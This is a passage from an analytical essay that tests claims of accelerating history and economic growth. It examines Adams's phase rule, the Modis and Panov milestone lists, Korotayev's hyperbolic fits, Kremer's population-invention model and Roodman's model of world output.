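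Under hyperbolic growth, each break can multiply power by more than the last even as the intervals between breaks shrink. On the curve Y = 100/(100 − t), breaks at Y = 1, 2, 6 and 24 multiply power by 2, then 3, then 4, at intervals of 50, 33 and 12.5 years. Rundle must therefore either measure breaks by the amount of power they add or give up the assumption of exponential growth. Both measures, the amount added and the multiple, also assume that a break's effect on society depends on how much power has grown since the last one, and that claim needs its own evidence.

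### Trend and departure

A smooth curve can therefore support only the trend reading of "meta-break". Supporting the departure reading requires a measurement that lies above the curve by more than the usual scatter, and extending the curve cannot produce one.

Such a departure can be hard to see at first. Suppose an economy has always grown by 1% a year, and b then changes from 0 to 1, so that its growth becomes hyperbolic. After 10 years the economy is 0.5% larger than it would have been, after 20 years it is 2% larger, and after 50 years it is 21% larger. For the first two decades, an ordinary boom or recession could hide a change that would end in a singularity. A jump in the growth rate would be visible much sooner. If growth rose overnight from 3% a year to 10%, the economy would be 39% above its old path within five years.

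## Dating the turning points, from Henry Adams to Big History

Henry Adams (1838–1918) tried to supply the dates needed to describe history with a curve. He proposed one rule of acceleration in 1904 and another in 1909. Writers in Big History, a field that treats everything from the Big Bang to the present as one story, have since done the same with longer lists of dates and better statistics.

### Coal as a measure of progress

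Adams set out his "law of acceleration" in a chapter of his autobiography, which Yale Union's *In Comparison* reprints. Like many people in the nineteenth century, he measured progress by coal. He estimated that the useful power from the world's coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. By his account, the power that people got from each ton had tripled or quadrupled over those sixty years. The tonnage must therefore have grown only 16- to 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

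A constant ten-year doubling time is ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, Adams needed longer doubling times in earlier centuries, and he had no figures for them. He suggested 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and remarked that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He also offered a "formula of squares", in which the force acting on the human mind in one century is the square of the force in the century before. He conceded that he had chosen this formula for convenience and that any other would do as well.

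Adams predicted that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". Ten more doublings would have multiplied the power in use by about a thousand. World energy use grew roughly tenfold in the twentieth century, and more efficient machines make up only a small part of the difference.

### Phases that shrink by square roots

Henry Adams finished "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" in January 1909. After his death, his brother Brooks published it in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from the physicist Willard Gibbs, who had worked out the conditions under which a substance exists as a solid, a liquid or a vapour. Adams supposed that human thought changes phase too. He put a Religious Phase before 1600 and a Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, from 1600 to 1900. He expected an Electric Phase to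 follow, and then an Ethereal Phase in which people would think in pure mathematics.

In Henry Adams's scheme, the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, so the Religious Phase must have lasted 300² years, or 90,000. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, or about 17, and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last √17 years, or roughly four, so Adams expected thought to reach its limit in 1921.

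This is also a rule about the size of breaks, of the kind that Hegel hoped for but could not give. Adams made the average motion of each phase the square of the motion before it, with 6, 36 and 1,296 as sample values. The next value would be about 1.7 million, so successive breaks multiply the motion by 6, then 36, then 1,296. Every break is larger than the last, but only because Adams started with a number greater than 1. If he had started with 1, the motion would never change, and if he had started with a half, it would slow down.

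The durations have the same defect. The square root of 300 years depends on the unit of time, so counting in months or days instead of years would give different dates for the turning points.

| Unit | Religious Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
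| Months | 1,080,000 years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |

If the phases are measured in months, the Mechanical Phase lasts 3,600, the Electric Phase lasts 60, and the whole series ends more than three years before Adams finished the essay. Even if they are measured in years, the rule gives no reason to stop at the fourth phase. Later phases would last 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years, approaching one year but never falling below it, so they would continue for ever at about one a year.

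Adams also considered extending the Mechanical Phase by a hundred years, to 2000. It would then last 400 years, the next two phases would last 20 and 4.5 years, and the series would end, he wrote, in "about 2025". Korotayev points out that this is close to the dates later writers got from population figures and lists of events. The closeness means little, because the series ends 20 to 25 years after whatever date one picks for the end of the Mechanical Phase. Adams thought a physicist might pick 1870, about when the dynamo came into use. The series would then end in about 1890.

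### The modern lists

The best-known modern version is Ray Kurzweil's chart *Countdown to Singularity*, from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, from gaps of about a billion years after events billions of years ago to gaps of decades after events in the last few centuries.

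Kurzweil expected the singularity, his term for a period of change too fast and deep to see beyond, in about 2045. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum asked why it was not "right on our doorstep", since the line on Kurzweil's graph reaches a gap of zero at the present. Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a plot with two logarithmic axes, and that growth should be judged on an ordinary time axis. In The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that any graph of this type shows a singularity at the present. A logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches the present, and a line on which gaps shrink towards that point will reach zero there if extended. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he meant the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinity.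 This clarifies his use of the word but doesn't answer Kelly's point about the graph.

Most later analysis uses two lists with exact dates. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster based in Switzerland, compiled 28 milestones from thirteen sources, beginning with the Big Bang and ending with the internet and the human genome. Kurzweil charted this list too, without the Big Bang. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

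Panov also found a rule for his list, in which each phase is shorter than the one before by a constant factor of about 2.67. The rule avoids Adams's trouble with units because dividing by 2.67 gives the same result in months as in years. Starting from four billion years, it puts the next revolutions 1.5 billion, 560 million, 210 million and 79 million years before the end of the series. Panov's list has 1.5 billion, about 550 million, 235 million and 66 million. Phases that shrink this way run out at a finite date, which Panov calculated to be 2004.

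### A hyperbola through the milestones

Korotayev's reanalysis starts by turning gaps into rates. Modis dates the Industrial Revolution 225 years before 2000, and his next milestone, the cluster that includes electricity, the car and the aeroplane, 100 years before. The gap is 125 years, so the rate of major change after the Industrial Revolution was 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. Korotayev did this for each milestone except the last, and then looked for the singularity date that gave the best fit. The result was

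y = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. For 1775 the formula gives 0.0081, almost exactly the listed rate. The fit has an R² of 0.999, which means that the formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation. Panov's list gave 1.886/(2027 − t), with an equally high R².

If this pattern were exponential, as Kurzweil called it, the gaps would halve at regular intervals. In Modis's list, the gap takes two billion years to fall from two billion years to one billion. Near the end, it falls from 125 years to 50 within 125 years. Modis gets an exponential because he plots the gaps against each milestone's number in the list instead of its date. Each gap is shorter than the last by a roughly constant factor, which makes the pattern hyperbolic in calendar time.

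A formula can miss by a good deal and still have an R² of 0.999, because the fit is to logarithms and the gaps range from six billion years to 45 years. On Modis's dates, the typical error is about 20%. The worst error is for the gap between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, which is 1.65 million years in the list and 1.07 million by the formula.

The singularity date is much less certain than the shape of the curve. Moving the singularity by 29 years changes the expected gap after a milestone of a million years ago by only 0.003%, so the early milestones barely affect the estimated date, which depends on the last few entries. Different methods therefore give different dates for the same list. For Panov's list, Panov himself got 2004, Korotayev 2027, and Bellina and colleagues 2016. For Modis's list, Korotayev got 2029, while Bellina and colleagues got about 2058, give or take 18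 years. However, Modis counted his dates back from 2000, and Bellina and colleagues counted them back from 2020, which moved his internet milestone to 2015. Correcting this changes their estimate to about 2038.

### What the formula implies for the present

For October 2026, Korotayev's formula gives a rate of 2.054 divided by 2.2, or about 0.9 milestones per year. If the pattern still held, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would now arrive about once a year. If we start from Modis's last milestone, in 1995, and use the formula to calculate the gap before each new one, the next milestones fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A compiler could probably find a candidate for each date, but it is unlikely that any historian would rank all four with the invention of writing.

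Some Big Historians do expect something extraordinary near the singularity. Akop Nazaretyan, whose work Korotayev discusses at length, thought the curve turns vertical around the middle of this century. He expected a transition much more profound than the agricultural and modern revolutions. This is very nearly the same idea as Rundle's meta-break, except that Nazaretyan gave it a date.

Korotayev, by contrast, thinks the singularity in his own formula marks the point where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown, and that the slowdown has already begun. His main evidence is that world population stopped following its own hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, decades before that curve's singularity. He also cites work on slowing economic and scientific growth. He sees "no reason, after Kurzweil, to expect an unprecedented" acceleration of technology.

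Korotayev is right that the curve has to fail, but his list doesn't show it failing. The formula predicts a gap of 38 years after the 1950 milestone, and Modis gives 45. For the milestone before that, the formula predicts 63 years and Modis gives 50. Errors of this size occur throughout the list, so they don't indicate a slowdown after 1970. The evidence for a slowdown comes from population and economic data, which don't depend on the milestones.

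Breaks could continue during a slowdown. David LePoire, whom Korotayev quotes, points out that half of the discoveries on a logistic curve come after its midpoint. He counts three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilisation) and expects about three more, at a slower pace. On this view, the present could still be a historical break, but the curve would give no reason to think it the largest.

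### A ceiling on complexity

Modis also rejects the singularity. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he returned to his milestones twenty years after first publishing them and compared two ways of continuing the series. The gaps between milestones keep shrinking on an exponential curve, but on a logistic curve they shrink only until about now and then lengthen.

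| Next milestones | 29th | 30th | 31st | 32nd | 33rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Logistic | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 | 2270 | 2515 |

The exponential version would put infinitely many milestones before about 2022. Modis sees no new milestone comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy since his list ended, and takes this as evidence for the logistic curve. He suggests achievements in AI, robotics, bioengineering and other fields might together make up the milestone of 2033.

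The strict exponential has clearly failed, since it required infinitely many breaks before 2022. The evidence for the logistic curve is much weaker than the evidence against the exponential. Modis says that the two curves describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point. His exponential predicts a gap of about 29 years after the 1950 milestone, but the gap in his list is 45 years. If he had ended the list with the personal computer of the late 1970s instead of the internet, the exponential would have fitted that gap too. The other evidence is that nothing comparable has happened since, but this depends on Modis's own judgement about what counts, and recent decades are the hardest to judge.

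Modis's method also bears directly on whether breaks get larger. He fits the complexity that each milestone adds, which he defines as its importance divided by the time until the next milestone. Because he assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important, complexity is one divided by the gap. A gap of 2,470 years followed the wheel and writing, and one of 123 years followed the Industrial Revolution, so from the dates alone he calculates that the Industrial Revolution added 20 times as much complexity.

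By this definition, breaks that come faster are automatically larger. Measuring size by his "importance" instead would make all the breaks equally large, again by assumption. Neither measure can test Rundle's claim that breaks grow more powerful each time. The definition also gives odd results at the end of the list. The complexity added by the internet can't be calculated until the next milestone occurs, and if none occurred for a thousand years, the calculated value would be very small, however much the internet had changed people's lives.

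Modis supports his forecast with an analogy from physics. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the mixture is easy to describe at the start, when the cream lies on top, and at the end, when it is spread evenly. It is most complex in between. He argues that the universe follows the same course and is now near its peak complexity. But the argument applies to closed systems, which exchange nothing with their surroundings, and Modis himself describes the world of his milestones as open. The Earth constantly receives energy from the sun, so the analogy doesn't show when complexity on Earth must peak.

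### Milestones that combine

Bellina and colleagues tried to explain the hyperbola instead of only fitting it. They built on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Suppose there are M milestones, and a combination of i of them succeeds at a rate proportional to αⁱ, where α is less than 1, so that larger combinations succeed less often. Adding up αⁱ for all the possible combinations gives (1 + α)^M − 1. With three milestones and α = 0.67, the singles contribute 2.0, the pairs 1.3 and the one triple 0.3, for a total of about 3.7 before rounding each part.

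When M is large, the −1 has little effect, and each new milestone multiplies the rate of further milestones by 1 + α. This produces the same hyperbola in time that Korotayev found. The best fit for α was 0.67 on Modis's list and 0.84 on Panov's. When run in steps, the model put the next two of Modis's milestones in 2045 and 2065. Correcting the twenty-year error in the dates moves them to 2025 and 2045.

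The mechanism is reasonable for inventions, since a car combines an engine, wheels and a road. It makes less sense for the entries on these lists. Later societies could not combine the extinction of the dinosaurs with the alphabet, and a list of two or three dozen major events leaves out nearly all the tools and ideas that people did combine. The lists' fit to the curve does not resolve this problem, because a very simple habit of list-making produces the same curve.

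### Equal numbers at every scale

Imagine a compiler, working in the year D, who chooses events so that each is q times as long ago as the next. An event T years before D has its successor T/q years before D. The gap between them is T(1 − 1/q), and one divided by the gap is

rate = C/T = C/(D − t), where C = q/(q − 1).

This is Korotayev's hyperbola, which becomes infinite in D, the year the compiler drew up the list. With three events for every tenfold step back in time, q is 2.15, and the events fall 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years before D. This gives a C of 1.87, compared with 2.05 in Korotayev's fit to Modis's list and 1.89 in his fit to Panov's.

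The real lists do spread their events fairly evenly over the tenfold steps:

| Years before 2000 | Modis (without the Big Bang) | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 to 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | 2 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 4 | 2 |
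| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 | 2 |

With perfectly even spacing, the singularity would fall in about 2000, when Modis and Panov drew up their lists. Korotayev's dates are a little under thirty years later, most likely because compilers hesitate to call something a turning point when it is only a few years old. This hesitation makes the latest gaps longer than even spacing would and pushes the fitted date into the near future.

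Even spacing doesn't prove that the acceleration is an illusion, because an unbiased list would look the same if major changes really had followed a hyperbola that becomes infinite around now. Lists from other periods could distinguish the two explanations. A well-informed compiler in 1800 should have found a singularity in the twenty-first century if the acceleration is real, but soon after 1800 if it comes from the way people make lists.

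Adams wrote in 1909 and expected the end in 1921, which is suggestive, but his date depended so much on his choice of units that it is weak evidence. Chronologies compiled in earlier centuries would be a better test. Removing the recent entries from a modern list would not work, because if the intervals between events shrink toward 2000, the remaining events still converge on that date.

### Memory and the agreement between lists

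In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber observed that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years, or 2⁹ human lifetimes, seem to shrink to zero within the next few decades. He also asked whether this pattern is "just a by-product of the way humans allocate memory space to past events". Schmidhuber (2012) repeated both the observation and the question in an update.

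If people give about as much attention to the last ten years as to the ninety before them, and as much again to the nine hundred before those, their lists of turning points will have about as many entries from each of these periods. They might do this because recent events left more records and still affect us. They also group older events together. One of Modis's milestones combines the Cambrian explosion with the first trees, insects and reptiles, which arose over more than 200 million years. Another combines the transistor, nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and Sputnik, which all fit into about twenty years. Someone who divided the past as finely as the present would list many more ancient milestones, with much shorter gaps between them.

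The fit also uses only the dates, not the events attached to them. A popular version of Modis's list dates the invention of agriculture to 19,200 years ago, which Korotayev treats as a misprint for 11,000. The list in Modis's 2024 paper again puts agriculture at 19,200, with techniques for starting fire at 11,000. Both dates stay in the list whichever one belongs to agriculture, so the hyperbola is the same.

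Korotayev himself writes that he has many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events, and that he took the lists seriously only when he saw how closely the two fits agreed. Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and had no sources in common. Modis used Western works, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists writing in Russian. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both lists, and the two hardly match between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Yet the singularity dates from the two fits are only two years apart. When Korotayev let the exponent on the time remaining until the singularity vary, he got 1.003 for one list and 1.01 for the other, close to the exponent of exactly 1 in a simple hyperbola.

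The similar spacing of events in Modis's and Panov's lists is the best argument for them, and it does rule out one man's taste as the source of the curve. But two compilers who recorded the same real turning points ought to agree on the events too, and Modis and Panov mostly disagree, as one would expect if they shared a bias in how they looked back rather than a set of facts. Using different sources would not have protected them from a bias that affects historians everywhere. Both worked around 2000 and chose at most two or three dozen events to cover billions of years. Even spacing on a logarithmic scale always gives a power of 1, and with two or three events per tenfold step it gives a constant between 1.5 and 1.9.

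Korotayev also draws on calculations by Alexey Fomin. During human history, the world's population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. Korotayev sees a causal link, since more people means more inventors, so the next revolution comes sooner. But the factors would match even without a causal link. If population is inversely proportional to the time left before about 2027, and the time left before roughly that date shrinks by a factor of 2.7 from one revolution to the next, then population must grow by the same factor.

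The proposed cause is still worth examining separately from the lists of turning points. Estimating how many people were alive in 1500 doesn't require deciding which events were important, and population estimates don't become more closely spaced toward the present simply because the recent past is easier to remember.

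## Population, ideas and accelerating growth

The main causal explanation for acceleration is a loop between population and invention. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky summarizes the loop as more ideas leading to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas.

If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. An invention helps everyone who learns of it, because one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another from using it, a property economists call nonrivalry. For most of history, extra food let more children survive, until the population had grown enough to bring living standards back to where they started, as Thomas Malthus argued in 1798. The larger population included more potential inventors, so the next round of invention and population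 growth took less time.

### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this loop into a few equations. Output Y depends on the level of technology A and the number of people p, while the amount of land stays fixed:

Y = A·p^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Income per person is Y/p, or A·p^(α−1). It falls as the population rises, because more people have to share the same land. Kremer assumes that the population grows or shrinks until income per person returns to some customary level, m. The population that a given technology can support is then

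p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so doubling the level of technology allows eight times as many people to live on the same land. The population's growth rate is therefore three times that of technology.

The last step is the link from people to ideas. If each person contributes the same amount g to the growth rate of technology, that rate is g·p, and therefore

growth rate of population = g·p/(1−α).

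This is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1. Kremer also tried a weaker assumption, that each invention adds a constant amount to technology instead of a constant percentage. The growth rate then rises with p^α, where α is roughly two-thirds. Growth still accelerates, because the extra inventors more than make up for the smaller percentage that each invention adds.

A different feedback loop, in which inventions make further inventions easier, could produce the same curve without any contribution from population. Kremer calculated that to match the historical figures, each doubling of technology would have to make its growth rate eight times higher. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but growth did not speed up nearly that much.

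Kremer tested his own version by comparing 37 estimates of world population, from 125,000 people a million years ago to 4.5 billion in 1980, with the population growth that followed each one. Each extra billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year, and this relationship accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. Giving more weight to longer periods reduced that share to 62% but hardly changed the relationship. Random errors in the population figures should weaken the relationship rather than create it, since an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast.

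### Regions cut off by rising seas

World population and its growth rate rose together, but many other things rose at the same time, so Kremer looked for separate societies to compare. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If people had started at about the same density everywhere, the larger regions would have had more inventors, and by 1500 they should have had better technology and more people per square kilometre.

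Kremer found the order he expected. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities, farming and calendars, then the hunter-gatherers of Australia. Tasmania came fourth. Its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and several other tools known on the mainland, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The chance of ranking the four larger regions correctly by luck is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

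Kremer then used the model to calculate population densities, choosing the value of g/(1−α) that gave the right answer for the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Calculated density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by choice) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The Old World has only about twice as much land as the Americas, but the calculation captures how hyperbolic growth turns a small lead into a huge one, which a simple proportion would miss. However, the calculated density for the Americas is too low by a factor of six, and the value that fits the Old World is more than six times the one Kremer got from world population. With that value, the Old World would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have reached an infinite population around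 1573. World population actually grew by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century.

The ranking holds despite these problems, but it has other possible explanations. A larger landmass offers more wild plants and animals to domesticate, and the biologist Jared Diamond later made this central to his explanation of the Old World's lead. With only four or five regions, the comparison can't separate the effect of having more inventors from the effect of having more species to domesticate. The comparison is still the best evidence for Kremer's mechanism, because it doesn't depend on small changes in ancient growth rates.

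### Doomsday and the fall in fertility

Von Foerster and his two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had no such mechanism behind their doomsday date of 13 November 2026. Bellina and colleagues give their 1960 curve in rounded form as

N = C/(D − t).

N is the world's population, t is the date and D is doomsday. With N in millions, C is about 215,000. The growth rate on this curve is one divided by the number of years left until D, so it can also be compared with the actual rate. The figures below up to 1980 come from Kremer's table, and those for 2024 come from the United Nations' population estimates of that year.

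| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) | Growth rate by the formula | Estimated growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1800 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 91 | 8.2 | 42% | 0.9% |

In early October 2026, just over five weeks before the predicted date, the formula gives more than two trillion people. Kremer assumed the original prediction was a joke. But the formula matched actual population well for 20 years after its publication, and in 1960 the population was growing even faster than the formula required. For the formula to hold, the growth rate had to keep rising after its 1968 peak, but during the 1970s it fell permanently below the required rate.

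Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Famine did not cause the drop, and people became much richer over the same period. The demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates, broke the link between higher output and population growth. Greater output used to mean more surviving children, but now it mostly means higher incomes, and people with higher incomes tend to have fewer children.

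A fuller version of Kremer's model produces the same sequence. Because families can only have children so fast, population can't keep up once technology improves quickly enough, and income per person starts to rise. Kremer lists several reasons why higher incomes then reduce births, including the value of parents' time, longer education and better-paid work for women. In his account, the loop eventually ends itself by making people rich. However, he was writing 25 years after the peak, and he built the fall in births into the model because surveys had already found it.

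Technology can keep improving after extra output stops increasing the population, but there is much less reason to expect it to accelerate. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson considers models in which new ideas become harder to find, so the population must grow just to sustain exponential growth. In these models, growth becomes faster than exponential again only if extra output once more produces extra researchers, whether human or, as some economists now suggest, artificial.

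### Roodman's model of world output

Population may no longer be the best quantity to follow, since output has kept growing strongly while births have fallen. Output also accelerated more sharply than population in the past. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) estimates that, from the year 1 to 1973, output per person above bare subsistence rose in proportion to world population. The total surplus therefore grew with the square of the population, quadrupling when the population doubled.

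The economist David Roodman tracked world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 in his 2020 essay for Coefficient Giving. The series starts at $1.6 billion a year, which is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400, in 1990 dollars. It ends at $73.6 trillion.

Roodman uses a small example to explain why reinvestment can accelerate growth. Suppose output is technology multiplied by all the other inputs, such as workers, machines and skills, and that both start at 1. If each generation increases the other inputs by the amount of current output but leaves technology alone, output grows exponentially, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. If it increases technology by the same amount too, both go from 1 to 2 to 6, and output goes from 1 to 4 to 36, growing fourfold and then ninefold. Both kinds of investment are possible at once because an idea used in one factory can still be used in another.

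Roodman then added chance to the hyperbolic equation. A plague or a burst of invention changes output today, and because growth depends on output, it also changes later growth. Simulated histories that start from the same point in 10,000 BC therefore diverge widely. In one of Roodman's first 20 runs, the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it had not exploded by AD 5000.

Starting from actual output in 2019 gave a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) gives the same median. If world output follows a smooth curve through the data and becomes infinite in 2047, it passes $500 trillion in 2037 and grows by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026. Actual output grew by a little over a fifth in those years, at roughly 3% a year outside the pandemic.

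In the model, the chance that no explosion ever occurs is 1 in 10^69. That probability means little by itself, because it accounts for random events and errors in fitting the curve but not for the possibility that growth follows some other equation. Roodman acknowledges this and does not treat 2047 as a forecast. He calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, and adds, "That and a dollar will buy you an apple." When he included natural resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

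Actual output since 10,000 BC mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This test was easy to pass, because the simulations range very widely and Roodman had fitted them to this same history. In a harder test, he fitted the model only to the data before a given date and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, three such results in a row somewhere among his 14 tests would have a probability of only about 1%. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past.

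### How much the early figures can support

Kremer's and Roodman's accounts both require growth to have been accelerating long before industrialization. Garfinkel (2020) examined the evidence for this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the data at least as well as an acceleration lasting thousands of years.

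His main objection is to the quality of the numbers. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer's appendix notes that his main source puts world population in 4000 BC at 7 million, while another puts it at 86.5 million.

The uncertainty about population in the year 1 matters even more. Kremer uses 170 million, which gives average growth of 0.037% a year over the previous 10,000 years and 0.073% from then until 1600, so the growth rate appears to double. Another source in his appendix has 256 million at about the same date, which makes the two rates almost equal, at 0.042% and 0.047%. With a third source's estimate of 300 million, growth slows slightly.

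More studies don't necessarily provide more evidence, because many reuse the same figures. Hanson (2000) describes a world output series whose population estimates come largely from the same two sources as Kremer's. Early output figures are also mostly population figures multiplied by an income close to subsistence, so they aren't independent evidence of the population trend.

Garfinkel also thinks Kremer overstates the role of invention in growth before industrialization. Farmers could also feed more people by clearing land, keeping more draught animals and spreading crops that others had already developed. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population estimates up to 1700, the plausible values of b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 and includes zero, the exponential case.

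Roodman replied that any b above zero is enough for a singularity, and he estimates b at about 0.55 for output. He is right that rejecting Kremer's exact rule doesn't rule out a weaker loop. But the data up to 1700 don't establish one either, so the case for a weaker loop before industrialization depends largely on the theory.

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration. But he argued that removing them leaves people close to their prior beliefs, and that a smooth curve is the simpler starting assumption. A model with three separate exponential eras has more numbers to adjust, he argued, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits the period since 1500 badly, because growth kept speeding up within what should be a single era. He added that the belief in separate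 revolutions comes from the same sort of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts.

Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also show rising growth after 1500, so data from those years can't settle the question. His answer is persuasive, since nobody expects the world economy to change from one steady growth rate to another overnight. But it makes his alternative harder to test, because a transition of flexible length can match almost any one-time acceleration.

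### One curve or several steps

Ron Nielsen defends the smooth curve much more strongly, arguing in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) that hyperbolic growth creates the illusion of a sudden takeoff. World population took all of human existence to reach its first billion, around 1800, then about 130 years to add the second and 29 to add the third. On an ordinary graph, the line looks flat for millennia and then shoots upwards. But on a graph of one divided by the population, hyperbolic growth is a straight line sloping down, with no point where a takeoff begins.

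Nielsen's argument is sound as mathematics. If growth is hyperbolic, asking when it took off is a mistake, and a historian who explains the slow part by stagnation and the fast part by a revolution is explaining a feature of the graph. His claim that actual growth was hyperbolic needs separate evidence, and his preferred graph, which plots the reciprocal of population, makes departures from the curve hard to see. His formula gives 3.1 billion people in 1970, when there were 3.7 billion. On his graph, that gap of more than half a billion people is the difference between 0.32 and 0.27, which is barely visible on a scale that starts near 6 in the year 1.

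That gap is also a problem for Nielsen's claim that growth began moving to a slower path around 1950. By his own formula, population ran above the curve for about 60 years afterward, probably because vaccines, antibiotics and better sanitation reduced deaths before births fell. This was an acceleration with a separate cause, which he says the record does not contain.

Different mechanisms can produce the same curve, so Nielsen's further inference that one curve must mean one mechanism does not follow. Bellina and colleagues derive hyperbolic population growth from the number of possible pairs of people, which rises with the square of the population, and do not mention inventors. Their mechanism is hard to believe as biology, since people in a larger population do not each have proportionately more children, but it fits the data as well as Kremer's.

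Growth can accelerate smoothly in an economy whose parts each grow at a constant rate. Suppose a traditional economy of size 100 grows by 0.1% a year, and a new industry of size 1 grows beside it by 2% a year. The whole economy grows by about 0.1% a year at first, 0.2% after a century, 0.7% after two, 1.5% after three and 1.9% after four. Anyone with only the totals would see growth accelerate for four centuries and might look for a feedback loop, although the only new event was the industry's appearance. Christiano suggested that farming may have changed growth in this way, as the food people produced overtook the food they found.

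In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford describes a feedback process that looks continuous over thousands of years but like a series of separate inventions up close. Most of these inventions are small, but he thinks farming and industry each reorganised civilisation. His description fits both sides of the dispute because it leaves open whether the large steps were bigger than a smooth process with ordinary luck would produce.

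The two readings have different consequences for the idea of a meta-break. If one smooth curve fits all of history, the loop is enough to explain why the world's growth sped up in the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, though not why industry began in Britain rather than China. The growth rate would always have been rising, so there would be no separate breaks to compare in size. If growth came in steps, the breaks are real, but each needs its own cause, such as the domestication of cereals or the use of coal. Those causes give no reason to expect another step, or to expect it to be larger. Rundle's argument combines the breaks of the stepped reading with the expectation of acceleration that comes from the smooth one.

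Roodman's results suggest that growth tends to accelerate, but that nineteenth-century growth was still unusually fast relative to that trend. All four of his readings from 1990 to 2019 fall below the trend, because world output grew more slowly than expected from earlier history.

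## Whether each break is larger than the last

If growth came in steps, one can compare their sizes. Modis's measure depends on how quickly breaks follow one another, and the comparison needs one that doesn't. Robin Hanson's work provides such a measure, the factor by which each break speeds up economic growth.

### Hanson's growth modes

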